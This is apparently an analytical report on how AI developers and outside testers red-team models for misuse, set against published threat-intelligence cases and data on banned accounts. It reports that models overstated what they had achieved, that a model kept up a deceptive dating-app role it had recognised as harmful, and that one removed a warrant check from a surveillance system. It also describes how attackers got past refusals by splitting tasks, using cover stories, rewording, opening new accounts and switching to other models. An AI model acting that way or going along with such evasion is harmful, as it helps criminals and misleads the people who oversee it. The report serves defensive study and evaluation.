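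Two of the scoring rules reflect attackers' habits. Because attackers split a task into smaller requests (decomposition), graders judge the conversation as a whole, and three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. Graders also ignore the cover stories attackers use, such as claiming to be a professional security tester, and score what the user requested. Both rules apply general threat intelligence to all attackers, which is not the same as emulating a particular one.

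In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. A language model judged each response and counted it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

The gap is too large to be explained by a few prompts, and it supports the paper's argument that an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. The individual percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on the mix of prompts that Scale's staff chose to write. They also count every violation equally, although Scale's own scoring rules grade violations by severity.

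The published test also differs from the one the paper recommends, which is to test a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and then have experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. All 1,849 prompts in the published test were single-turn, with one message and one reply. This test has the same limits as the one-prompt test for rental fraud, and it also does not check whether the code works. The low rates for closed models may therefore understate what a patient attacker could get from them, and some of the open-weight model's violations may have been code that would not run.

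Scale's commercial interest affects how far to rely on its account. Its article opens with a week of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation regulator in November 2026. Scale acknowledges that all had ordinary technical causes, then asks readers to imagine the same week "caused on purpose". Scale sells tests, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, and its customers include developers of frontier models, the group that did best. Neither fact shows that the figures are wrong, but an outside group would need the prompts and the judge's instructions to check them.

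### What developers disclose about their tests

System cards describe tests closer to those that decide whether a model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The card and a later report from one of OpenAI's outside testers describe in fair detail who tested for misuse.

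| Tester | What it tested | Access | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal red team | Jailbreaks for computer attacks and biology | The protected model, its private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies | An estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated work |
| Four unnamed private organisations | Jailbreaks | A testing API that showed which layer had blocked a request | None |
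| Irregular, a security company | Ability to carry out computer attacks | Isolated test systems without the public internet | None |
| SecureBio, a non-profit, on GPT-6 Astra | Biological knowledge, agent tasks and refusals | Versions with and without safeguards | None |
| SecureBio, on GPT-6.2 Astra | The same areas | Versions with and without safeguards | 18 days |

The dedicated search for jailbreaks focused on computer attacks and biology, where OpenAI fears catastrophic harm. OpenAI's scenarios for computer attacks include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Its three biology scenarios each involve a different pathogen and threat actor. OpenAI keeps the details secret because they could help an attacker, but it has shown them to selected outsiders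 for comment.

These scenarios describe an attacker more fully than most of the instructions in the 228 exercises do. OpenAI considers lone individuals, groups, state programmes and insiders, and its description of computer attacks includes repeated attempts, work split across several accounts and the takeover of a trusted user's account. But the biological scenarios belong to worst-case testing, because OpenAI built them around bottlenecks that subject experts had identified and does not link them to documented attempts.

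The card covers ordinary crime mostly in another section, where OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests from actual use, including some in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI reports that the new model handled requests to commit fraud or plan violence more safely. These tests run without the surrounding safeguards, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Determined red teamers test computer attacks and biology, adapting to each block, while the fraud tests use realistic requests but, as far as the card shows, no dedicated red team.

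OpenAI uses threat intelligence most clearly when it tests the monitors that watch for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The test examples include both borderline cases from real traffic and conversations that its technical investigations team wants the monitors to catch. Staff add artificial examples of behaviour they have not yet seen. OpenAI also builds practice environments from records of relevant use to train and test the model on computer attacks. It considers these much more realistic than its earlier, wholly artificial ones. When describing its jailbreak tests, OpenAI mentions known jailbreaks, variations on them and searches for new ones, but no profile of a group that had misused an earlier model.

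The source of the prompts can greatly affect a score. In one fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3% of attempts to get high-risk biological help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8%. For computer attacks, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. OpenAI says attacking models had generated these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly. To check that the new model had not merely learned to resist the attackers used in training, the company took half the prompts from an attacker kept out of training. The comparison helps track progress against those attacks, but it does not measure either model's general resistance to misuse.

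A red team's criteria for success also limit what it can report. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's standard, which is based first on how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and then on whether the jailbroken model remains capable. For computer attacks, OpenAI measures that capability with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working exploits. This is a sensible way to find the most dangerous jailbreaks, but a narrow trick that helped with only one kind of scam would probably rank low, even though it might be all a scammer needed. The internal team did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

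Only one of these outside engagements has a published timetable, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers the model's successor. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions of the model on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI offered advice on getting the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

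The most important finding was that a version with the biological classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. Earlier models tested the same way had refused all of them. In some cases the version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and went on helping. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so a tester with a customer's access would not have noticed the problem. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important because an attacker might get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

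The episode also shows how quickly test results go out of date. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor. By November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company was reporting that the new generation had lost some jailbreak resistance, and had responded by adjusting how the models handle high-risk requests.

OpenAI's account of the four private organisations also omits their names, how long they worked and how many people took part. It does not say whether they received threat intelligence or whom, if anyone, they imitated. Anthropic disclosed more, naming Trajectory Labs and reporting its ten sessions. OpenAI also describes how it restricts and bans suspicious accounts. The most relevant test for the rental fraudsters might be whether a red team can keep an account open, but OpenAI gives no results from such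 a test.

### Where contracts and criminal law stop testers

Some gaps in coverage come from a lack of permission rather than from the testers' priorities. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out. They could test only open-weight models whose licences allow it and one proprietary family that they had authority to test. Independent research therefore tends to cover the models that are legally easiest to attack, which may not be the ones most people use. Feffer and colleagues also withheld their full collection of attacks from the public because some responses contained usable instructions for causing harm.

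Child sexual abuse material is much harder to test for, because a successful test may itself be a crime. In most areas, a tester can request dangerous output, confirm that the model produced it and delete it. But a tester who gets an image generator to produce this material has created an illegal image. A good motive may not be a legal defence, even if the image is AI-generated.

American federal law bans possessing computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children being abused, and a separate statute covers obscene drawings and other artificial images of children. As of 2025, neither contained an exception for safety testing. The possession ban provides a defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities. That might protect a person who came across an image by accident, but it is of little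 use to a red team that needs hundreds of attempts to measure a failure rate.

English law raises a similar obstacle. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, and Parliament later extended it to "pseudo-photographs", which include realistic computer-generated images. A person accused of possessing such an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but the Act provides no equivalent general defence for making one, which is what a tester would do.

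Developers can work around the problem only in part. They can test whether a model refuses a written request, but go no further. They can also check separately whether an image model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children, then infer that a model capable of both might combine them. This reveals a risk but doesn't measure how well the safeguards withstand attack. OpenAI's benchmarks from actual use include a category for sexual content involving minors, so the company tests how its models respond to such conversations, but the fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and computer attacks instead. A low number of published findings about child abuse imagery is therefore poor evidence that models are safe in this respect, because lawful testers cannot look as hard as offenders can.

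In November 2025, the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to change this. Under the proposal, ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring in experts on AI and child safety to help keep the work secure and protect the testers' wellbeing. Independent researchers who ran the same tests without authorisation would still risk prosecution.

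## What investigations of individual attackers show

Developers keep records of what people who misuse their models ask for. Investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic study these records, close accounts and publish selected cases as threat reports. For a team that wants to emulate an attacker, these reports are the nearest equivalent to the intelligence report in a bank test.

### How developers find and identify attackers

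An investigation can begin when a safeguard blocks a request. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research on altering a virus, which led staff to investigate the people behind the request. An investigation can also begin with a pattern of use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that escaped notice at first and was detected only because its activity was so sustained.

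Many leads come from outside the company whose model is being misused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) credits Meta with the lead that exposed a Russian propagandist, and Anthropic found a political operation in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI. Public reporting and private exchanges between companies led Anthropic to the North Korean workers described in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), who had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences.

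Investigators then look for linked accounts and for traces of the work elsewhere. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one customer because the sites shared a hosting arrangement. It also found posts by Russian state media that matched Claude's output word for word.

Attribution, or deciding who is responsible, relies on clues of uneven quality. OpenAI doubted that one supposed Hong Kong consultancy was based there, because its staff wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China. Some users reveal who they are. Iranian propagandists connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, but told Claude which institutions they worked for. Members of a Cambodian scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Anthropic states its confidence in some of its conclusions. It has high confidence that one operation was linked to officials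 of the United Arab Emirates, but low confidence that someone recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

After banning an attacker, the developer usually adds the attacker's habits to its detection systems and warns other companies, but the operation may continue. The platform that had sent the blocked grant application regained access to Claude within days. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system that ran local models on local computers, so closing the account stopped further development but left the system working.

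A developer also sees only the part of an operation that happens on its own service. Anthropic can see someone preparing propaganda, but once it is published, the company must rely on public sources and other companies' data to follow it. In OpenAI's scam investigations, the main evidence of how much victims lost was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT.

### Why published cases are unusual

An operation becomes a published case only if it attracts attention, seems serious enough to investigate and is interesting enough to report. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. The report includes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion, and only one operation under the heading of fraud. Because the cases were selected this way, these counts don't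 show how common propagandists are relative to fraudsters.

OpenAI's choices also lean toward propaganda, which is the subject of *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and the company's October report.

Detection and publication probably favour different attackers. Large, persistent or careless operations are easier to detect, while foreign governments and new techniques make better reports. The three rental fraudsters, with a few accounts, innocuous requests and an old trick, would be unlikely to be detected or written up. Their absence from the case reports is therefore no evidence of how common they are. A case can still establish that somebody wanted to do a particular thing with a model, and how they went about it.

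The companies also have an interest in publishing dramatic cases, which advertise the power of their models and the skill of their investigators. Anthropic uses its biological cases to argue for restricting advanced biology to vetted users. But outside evidence supports some details. Microsoft published an account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian group, and the FBI had issued a public warning about the fake law firms in one of OpenAI's scam cases.

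### Three groups of intruders

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group that it detected in mid-September 2025. The group sought intelligence from about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the model. Claude looked for weak points, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the result for two to ten minutes.

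Those figures measure effort rather than success, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its output. Investigators reading transcripts have to do the same, because a model's report of success is weak evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

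GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Claude helped set up websites and send deceptive emails, ran some commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. People made each targeting decision and adjusted the agents' instructions.

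The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, wanted money. One French-speaking operator ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. This affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of that work. People set broad goals, often without understanding the systems they were attacking, and then tried to extort the victims.

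The affiliates' security was patchy. The French-speaking operator exposed a server address and several passwords. But Anthropic doesn't disclose what first alerted it to the affiliates or to GTG-20006, or how long either had been active by then. A red team would need both facts to compare its run with the attackers', since they show how much an attacker can do before anyone notices.

### A romance scam and two propaganda campaigns

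"Date Bait" is OpenAI's name for a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to help write social media adverts for an exclusive dating service. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". When a victim could pay no more, the scammers blocked him.

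The scammers also used the model to help run their business. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, helped to analyse the accounts and wrote daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI thinks the paid adverts were an important reason why victims responded.

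Office work was also central to one of the two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. There were some serious exceptions. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the model helped produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

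People did most of what made the campaign persuasive. The operators set up a research centre under a false identity and hired local staff, who apparently did honest research without knowing they worked for Russians. The operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI learned of the centre from internal reports the operators had asked ChatGPT to write. It placed the campaign in Category 5 of the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far propaganda spreads beyond its original audience. OpenAI had never before disrupted a campaign at that level, according to Bot Mutiny.

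The Iranian campaign aimed to place articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles under their names. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, draft the letters to editors and write batches of social media comments. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, carried nearly 100 of the articles. The comments drew little response. Antoniuk reports that the operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs and mostly wrote in Persian.

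A red team testing for propaganda would naturally ask the model for false stories and comments. It would have little reason to ask for a progress report to a manager, though the Russian operators used the model mainly for such reports. A judge who read one in isolation might not count it as harmful help, and refusing to write it would probably have done little more than delay the campaign.

### Cover stories and what happens after a refusal

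In computer attacks, people who misuse models usually claim to be security professionals. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. A criminal whom Anthropic caught in 2025, after attacks on at least 17 organisations, put the same claim in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read at every session, so there was no need to repeat it. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers had posed as students in hacking competitions to get past its Gemini model's safeguards. Honest professionals and students make the same requests every day.

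A cover story may include no explicit excuse. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to them in two weeks. The company's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic points out that no single conversation showed either the deception or the charges to users. In a few conversations, Claude's private reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

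Some attackers use no cover story. A Chinese contractor told Claude to act as an analyst of public opinion serving the Chinese government. A propagandist in Bangladesh sent requests through a program with "fake_news" in its name. Test prompts that openly state a harmful purpose are therefore more realistic than the rental-fraud example might suggest. But attackers who announce their purpose are the easiest to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in the case reports.

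After a block, investigators have seen attackers take all four of the ways out that were open to the rental fraudsters.

- Rewording. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese police surveillance programme. After further prompting, it named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. In another case, Claude questioned the political criteria a Russian operator used to score radio journalists in the Central African Republic, and the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.
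- New accounts. The propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 of them.
- Another model. A platform for virologists automatically sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.
- Doing without. OpenAI's model refused to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user's later status reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without it.

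Investigations have also found decomposition. An Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran divided the work into harmless-looking web development tasks. Claude refused nine of the user's ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. A test of only the open requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate and missed how the user obtained the tools. Ten requests from one person are too few to generalise from, but Trajectory Labs found the same weakness when it tested Fable 5.1.

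Developers can see only part of this behaviour. Since *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI has noted how easily attackers move between models, after realising that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic came from an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. Neither company's records alone would have shown the whole sequence.

### From chat windows to agent frameworks

The intrusion cases also show how quickly the method has changed. In the case that Anthropic published in August 2025, one criminal directed a coding agent through each attack. GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic detected in mid-September, had a custom framework that ran many agents with brief human approvals. By 2026, several attackers could download a framework instead of building one. Anthropic found PentAGI, a publicly available framework for offensive security work, or similar software in several of the operations.

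One French-speaking hacktivist, a person who breaks into systems for a political cause, used such a framework in spring 2026 against European political parties, news organisations and their suppliers. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets, and also built a search engine that let people look up by name individuals linked to the targeted political movement.

Attackers can use an agent framework to keep records between sessions. A group in the Chinese province of Hunan, which included two undergraduates, stored target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that its agents could resume where they had stopped. Some of the agents kept collecting information and searching for software flaws while the operators were away. Propagandists have also carried instructions from one session to the next. The operation linked to Emirati officials used a single file to give Claude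 the same political mission in hundreds of sessions.

This affects how tests should be worded as well as which software they should use. In such a system, the sentence that reveals the purpose may be in a file written weeks earlier, and the day's request may be only to continue. Scale AI's single-turn prompts could not reproduce this. A faithful test would need the file, the tools and enough time for the work to build up.

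People still choose the targets, review what the agents bring back and decide how to profit from it. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

### Surveillance as software work

Anthropic describes ten cases under surveillance, nearly all of them linked to governments and aimed at dissidents, minorities or communities abroad. The customers wanted different things from the model:

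- The consultant in Mali wanted an engineer, and used Claude to build a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards and compile files on their owners. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the step that asked for a warrant.
- A Chinese office that watches religious groups wanted analysts. One operator produced files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of the Falun Gong movement, work that would once have occupied a team.
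- An operator who knew no Arabic wanted an interpreter and a coach while trying to recruit informants against Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in.
- Two Iranian units wanted programmers for tools that identified and profiled social media users.

Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but complied with many of their requests for software. Most of those requests would look ordinary coming from another customer. Whether a browser extension, a database screen or a translation from Arabic serves surveillance depends on who commissions it and how they use it. A prompt set can include the rare request that reveals this purpose, but it can't reproduce the customer. A test for this kind of misuse would therefore have to examine whether staff and monitoring systems can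 recognise such a customer from months of ordinary requests.

### Scientists with research grants

Red-team scenarios for biology often feature a novice who wants to copy a known weapon, and Anthropic designed its biological classifier with such a person in mind. But the five people or groups in its published cases were all working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

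Their projects were dual-use, meaning the results could serve medicine or weapons. One group asked for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, to be carried out at a military institute. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another user had Claude draft an application in about an hour for a study of how viruses of the smallpox family disable immune defences. The remaining two used Claude in state-supported work on venoms and toxins, which they presented as a search for medicines. One of them asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports.

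The classifier blocked the first group's requests about altering the virus. It also kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, where the help was mostly clerical. The other three projects went ahead largely unhindered because the classifier wasn't built to stop work of that kind. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably tell a medical project from a weapons project at this level of expertise, and that developers need to check who users are and where they work.

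These cases partly fill a gap in the evidence testers can use to emulate attackers. Before September 2026, as far as Anthropic knew, no company had published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform, so testers had to imagine their attackers. They can now copy a documented type of user, a trained scientist with a plausible institution, a hidden location and a legitimate-sounding purpose. The cases do not show that novices are less of a concern. A classifier probably stops most novices at their first explicit request, and a single blocked request is rarely worth publishing as a case. A novice might also gain a great deal from a model, while a scientist with a real laboratory may gain little.

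### Old methods or a vanished skill gap

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to draw opposite lessons from their investigations. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Anthropic argues that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between government hackers and lone operators, and that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

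Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different crimes. OpenAI's conclusion rests mainly on propaganda and scams, where producing text was seldom the hardest part. In one Russian operation, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and OpenAI thinks this was because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. Similarly, in Anthropic's influence cases, most of the content attracted little or no genuine interest, and the widest audiences came from established broadcasters such as Russian state media.

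Intrusions are different because much of the work is technical labour that an agent can do. Anthropic agrees that even these attacks are familiar, relying on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, but it claims that one person can now carry out many of them at once. That is compatible with OpenAI's finding that attackers add AI to old methods.

The claim about skill is harder to support than the claim about labour. Many of Anthropic's examples involve people who were already skilled. GTG-20006 was a state espionage operation. One of the undergraduates in Hunan had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The people who used Claude for weapons software were already experts in the hardware. In these cases the model saved time or replaced colleagues rather than turning a beginner into an expert.

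Better evidence comes from people who did something they could not do alone. The recruiter in Syria could not have written in Arabic. The North Korean remote workers held engineering jobs, but Anthropic judged that they appeared unable to perform basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude. In both cases, investigators inferred what the users could do without the model, and neither case involved an advanced computer attack.

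Selective reporting may make the skill gap look smaller than it is, because a beginner who breaks into 14 organisations is more likely to be reported than one who spends a week with an agent and gets nowhere. Without data on the failures, nobody can calculate how much a model improves a beginner's chances. Anthropic's statement that its cases would previously have required teams of operators is an expert judgement with no comparison group to support it. A controlled experiment could provide one by giving people of similar ability the same task with and without a model.

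The two accounts suggest that a red team emulating an intruder should use familiar techniques through an agent framework, directed by a person who gives brief instructions and may have modest skills. A red team emulating a propagandist or scammer needs a way to reach people. OpenAI considers this reach the deciding factor, and a test that judges only the text leaves it out.

### Harm areas in cases and in tests

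Cases and published exercises overlap most in computer attacks and biology. Influence operations and surveillance make up much of the case reports but get little attention in the published exercises. One likely reason is that a single prompt rarely reveals either. Red teams also test areas missing from the case reports, such as requests for help planning violence.

Both records in this comparison are selective. Investigators publish the cases they find notable, which nearly always involve models less capable than the developer's best, and developers may test more than they disclose. A long list of cases in one area shows that people have tried this kind of misuse and gives developers real behaviour to copy when they test for it, but it doesn't prove that the area deserves more testing than another.

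| Harm area | Seen in published cases | Tested in published exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks | Espionage, extortion and hacktivism, increasingly through agent frameworks | Dedicated jailbreak searches by OpenAI, split-task sessions by Trajectory Labs and single-turn prompts by Scale AI |
| Biological misuse | Five cases of working scientists with dual-use projects | Dedicated jailbreak searches by OpenAI, and tests by SecureBio with and without safeguards |
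| Scams and fraud | Romance scams, fake law firms and deceptive dating apps | Difficult requests from actual use at OpenAI, with no dedicated red team disclosed |
| Influence operations | Nine cases from Anthropic, and four of the seven in OpenAI's February 2026 report | Outside the main focus of OpenAI's jailbreak search |
| Surveillance | Ten cases from Anthropic, mostly linked to governments | Outside the main focus of OpenAI's jailbreak search |
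| Conventional weapons | Six cases from Anthropic, in China, Russia and Yemen | New Anthropic tests of what models can do in targeting and weapons engineering, which measure ability rather than safeguards |
| Distillation (training a rival model on another's answers without permission) | Campaigns that Anthropic attributes to seven Chinese laboratories | Outside the main focus of OpenAI's jailbreak search |
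| Violence | Not among the seven areas in Anthropic's report | Part of OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks and of its difficult requests from actual use |
| Child sexual abuse material | Not among the seven areas in Anthropic's report | Responses to written conversations, because the law restricts tests that could produce images |

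## What the records of banned accounts show

Case reports describe the operations that investigators found most notable, so they can't show what most attackers ask a model to do. Records of banned accounts are better evidence for that, because they cover many more people. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, all of which Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through investigations and automated safeguards.

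For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to entries in ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in the edition they used and 482 techniques, counting sub-techniques (narrower variants). The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

### What attackers used Claude for

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
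|---|---|
| Evading defences by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Obfuscation, or disguising files and code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences such as security software | 54.9% |
| Process injection, or running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others on a network | 6.5% |

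Most account holders wanted attack tools and ways to hide them. Of the 574 accounts that developed capabilities, 560 worked on malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Four later stages of an attack together made up 8.7% of the observations: lateral movement, gaining wider permissions, taking data out, and disrupting or destroying systems. Attacks on cloud services were also less common than in intrusions generally.

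These percentages describe the use of Claude, which may be only part of an attack. An intruder could write malware with Claude and then explore the victim's network by hand or with another model, and Anthropic's records would show only the malware. So the 6.5% figure doesn't mean few attackers get far into a network. The published counts also don't separate requests that Claude fulfilled from those it refused.

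Four in five of the accounts misused Claude Code, so a tester who sends single messages to a bare model, as Scale AI did, does not reach the model the way most of these attackers did. The records also suggest placing less emphasis on exploits than OpenAI's search for jailbreaks did. Most of the banned accounts were used to seek malware, which often needs no exploit because an attacker can trick a victim into running it.

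The telecoms company Verizon used 11 months of the same data in its annual study of data breaches. It found that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques, and some with as many as 40 or 50 (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", which agrees with OpenAI's view that attackers add AI to old methods. But sorting behaviour into a catalogue of known techniques is likely to turn up known techniques, and all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue.

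### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's malicious intent is, their technical skill, their efforts to avoid detection and any intelligence about them.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. The API and coding agents score highest because they can automate actions.
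- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues add the scores instead, to catch incomplete cases. In a hypothetical case, a user with obvious criminal intent builds working malware and scores 25 for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but investigators find no victim and give no points for impact. Multiplying the scores gives a risk of zero, while adding them gives 55. Investigators can use the sum to identify accounts that deserve attention, but, as the researchers note, it doesn't estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

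The score was only weakly related to the attacker's technical skill. Because the score includes points for skill, the researchers removed those points before comparing the two. They found a correlation of *r* = 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, which means the two share about 8% of their variation. Ranking the accounts without the points for skill gave almost the same order, with the same six accounts at the top.

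The number of techniques was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as evidence that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That may be right, but beginners may also have asked for help with many techniques they could not use successfully.

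The low correlation with skill may also come partly from poor measurement. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and their use of tools. But a coding agent produces much of the work itself, so a grader may struggle to separate the user's ability from Claude's. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, meaning half the variation in each was noise, an observed correlation of 0.28 would correspond to a true one of 0.56. Nobody has published the actual reliabilities.

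Guru and colleagues sometimes describe the score as showing how much uplift a model gives, but it includes no comparison with other available means.

The high scorers differed from other accounts in how they used the model once they were inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts, and the researchers found no better single marker of a high score. This result may be partly circular, because the researchers say lateral movement is among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring. They don't report the comparison with that weight removed, though they did so for skill.

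The study found no statistically detectable difference between interfaces, even though the score gives more points for coding agents and the API. But only about 166 accounts did not use Claude Code, and even fewer must have used only the chat window, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Coverage by count, by frequency and by risk

A developer could use these records to check whether its tests cover what attackers ask for, but the result depends on how it measures coverage. The simplest way is to count catalogue entries. Fifteen prompts, one for each tactic in the company-network part of MITRE's October 2026 edition, would cover every tactic but less than 7% of the 227 techniques.

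Counting entries also gives a technique that one person tried the same weight as one that hundreds used. In Anthropic's data, the four most common techniques (developing capabilities, obfuscation, collecting local data and impairing defences) appear in about 574, 538, 465 and 457 accounts. These four are less than 1% of the 482 techniques but account for 2,034 observations, about 15% of the total. The remaining techniques average roughly 25 observations each.

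A more general measure allows for both frequency and risk:

coverage = (sum of *f* × *w* for the techniques tested) ÷ (sum of *f* × *w* for all techniques on the list),

where *f* is the number of accounts that used a technique and *w* is a weight for risk. Setting both to 1 for every technique gives coverage by count. Setting only *w* to 1 gives coverage by frequency.

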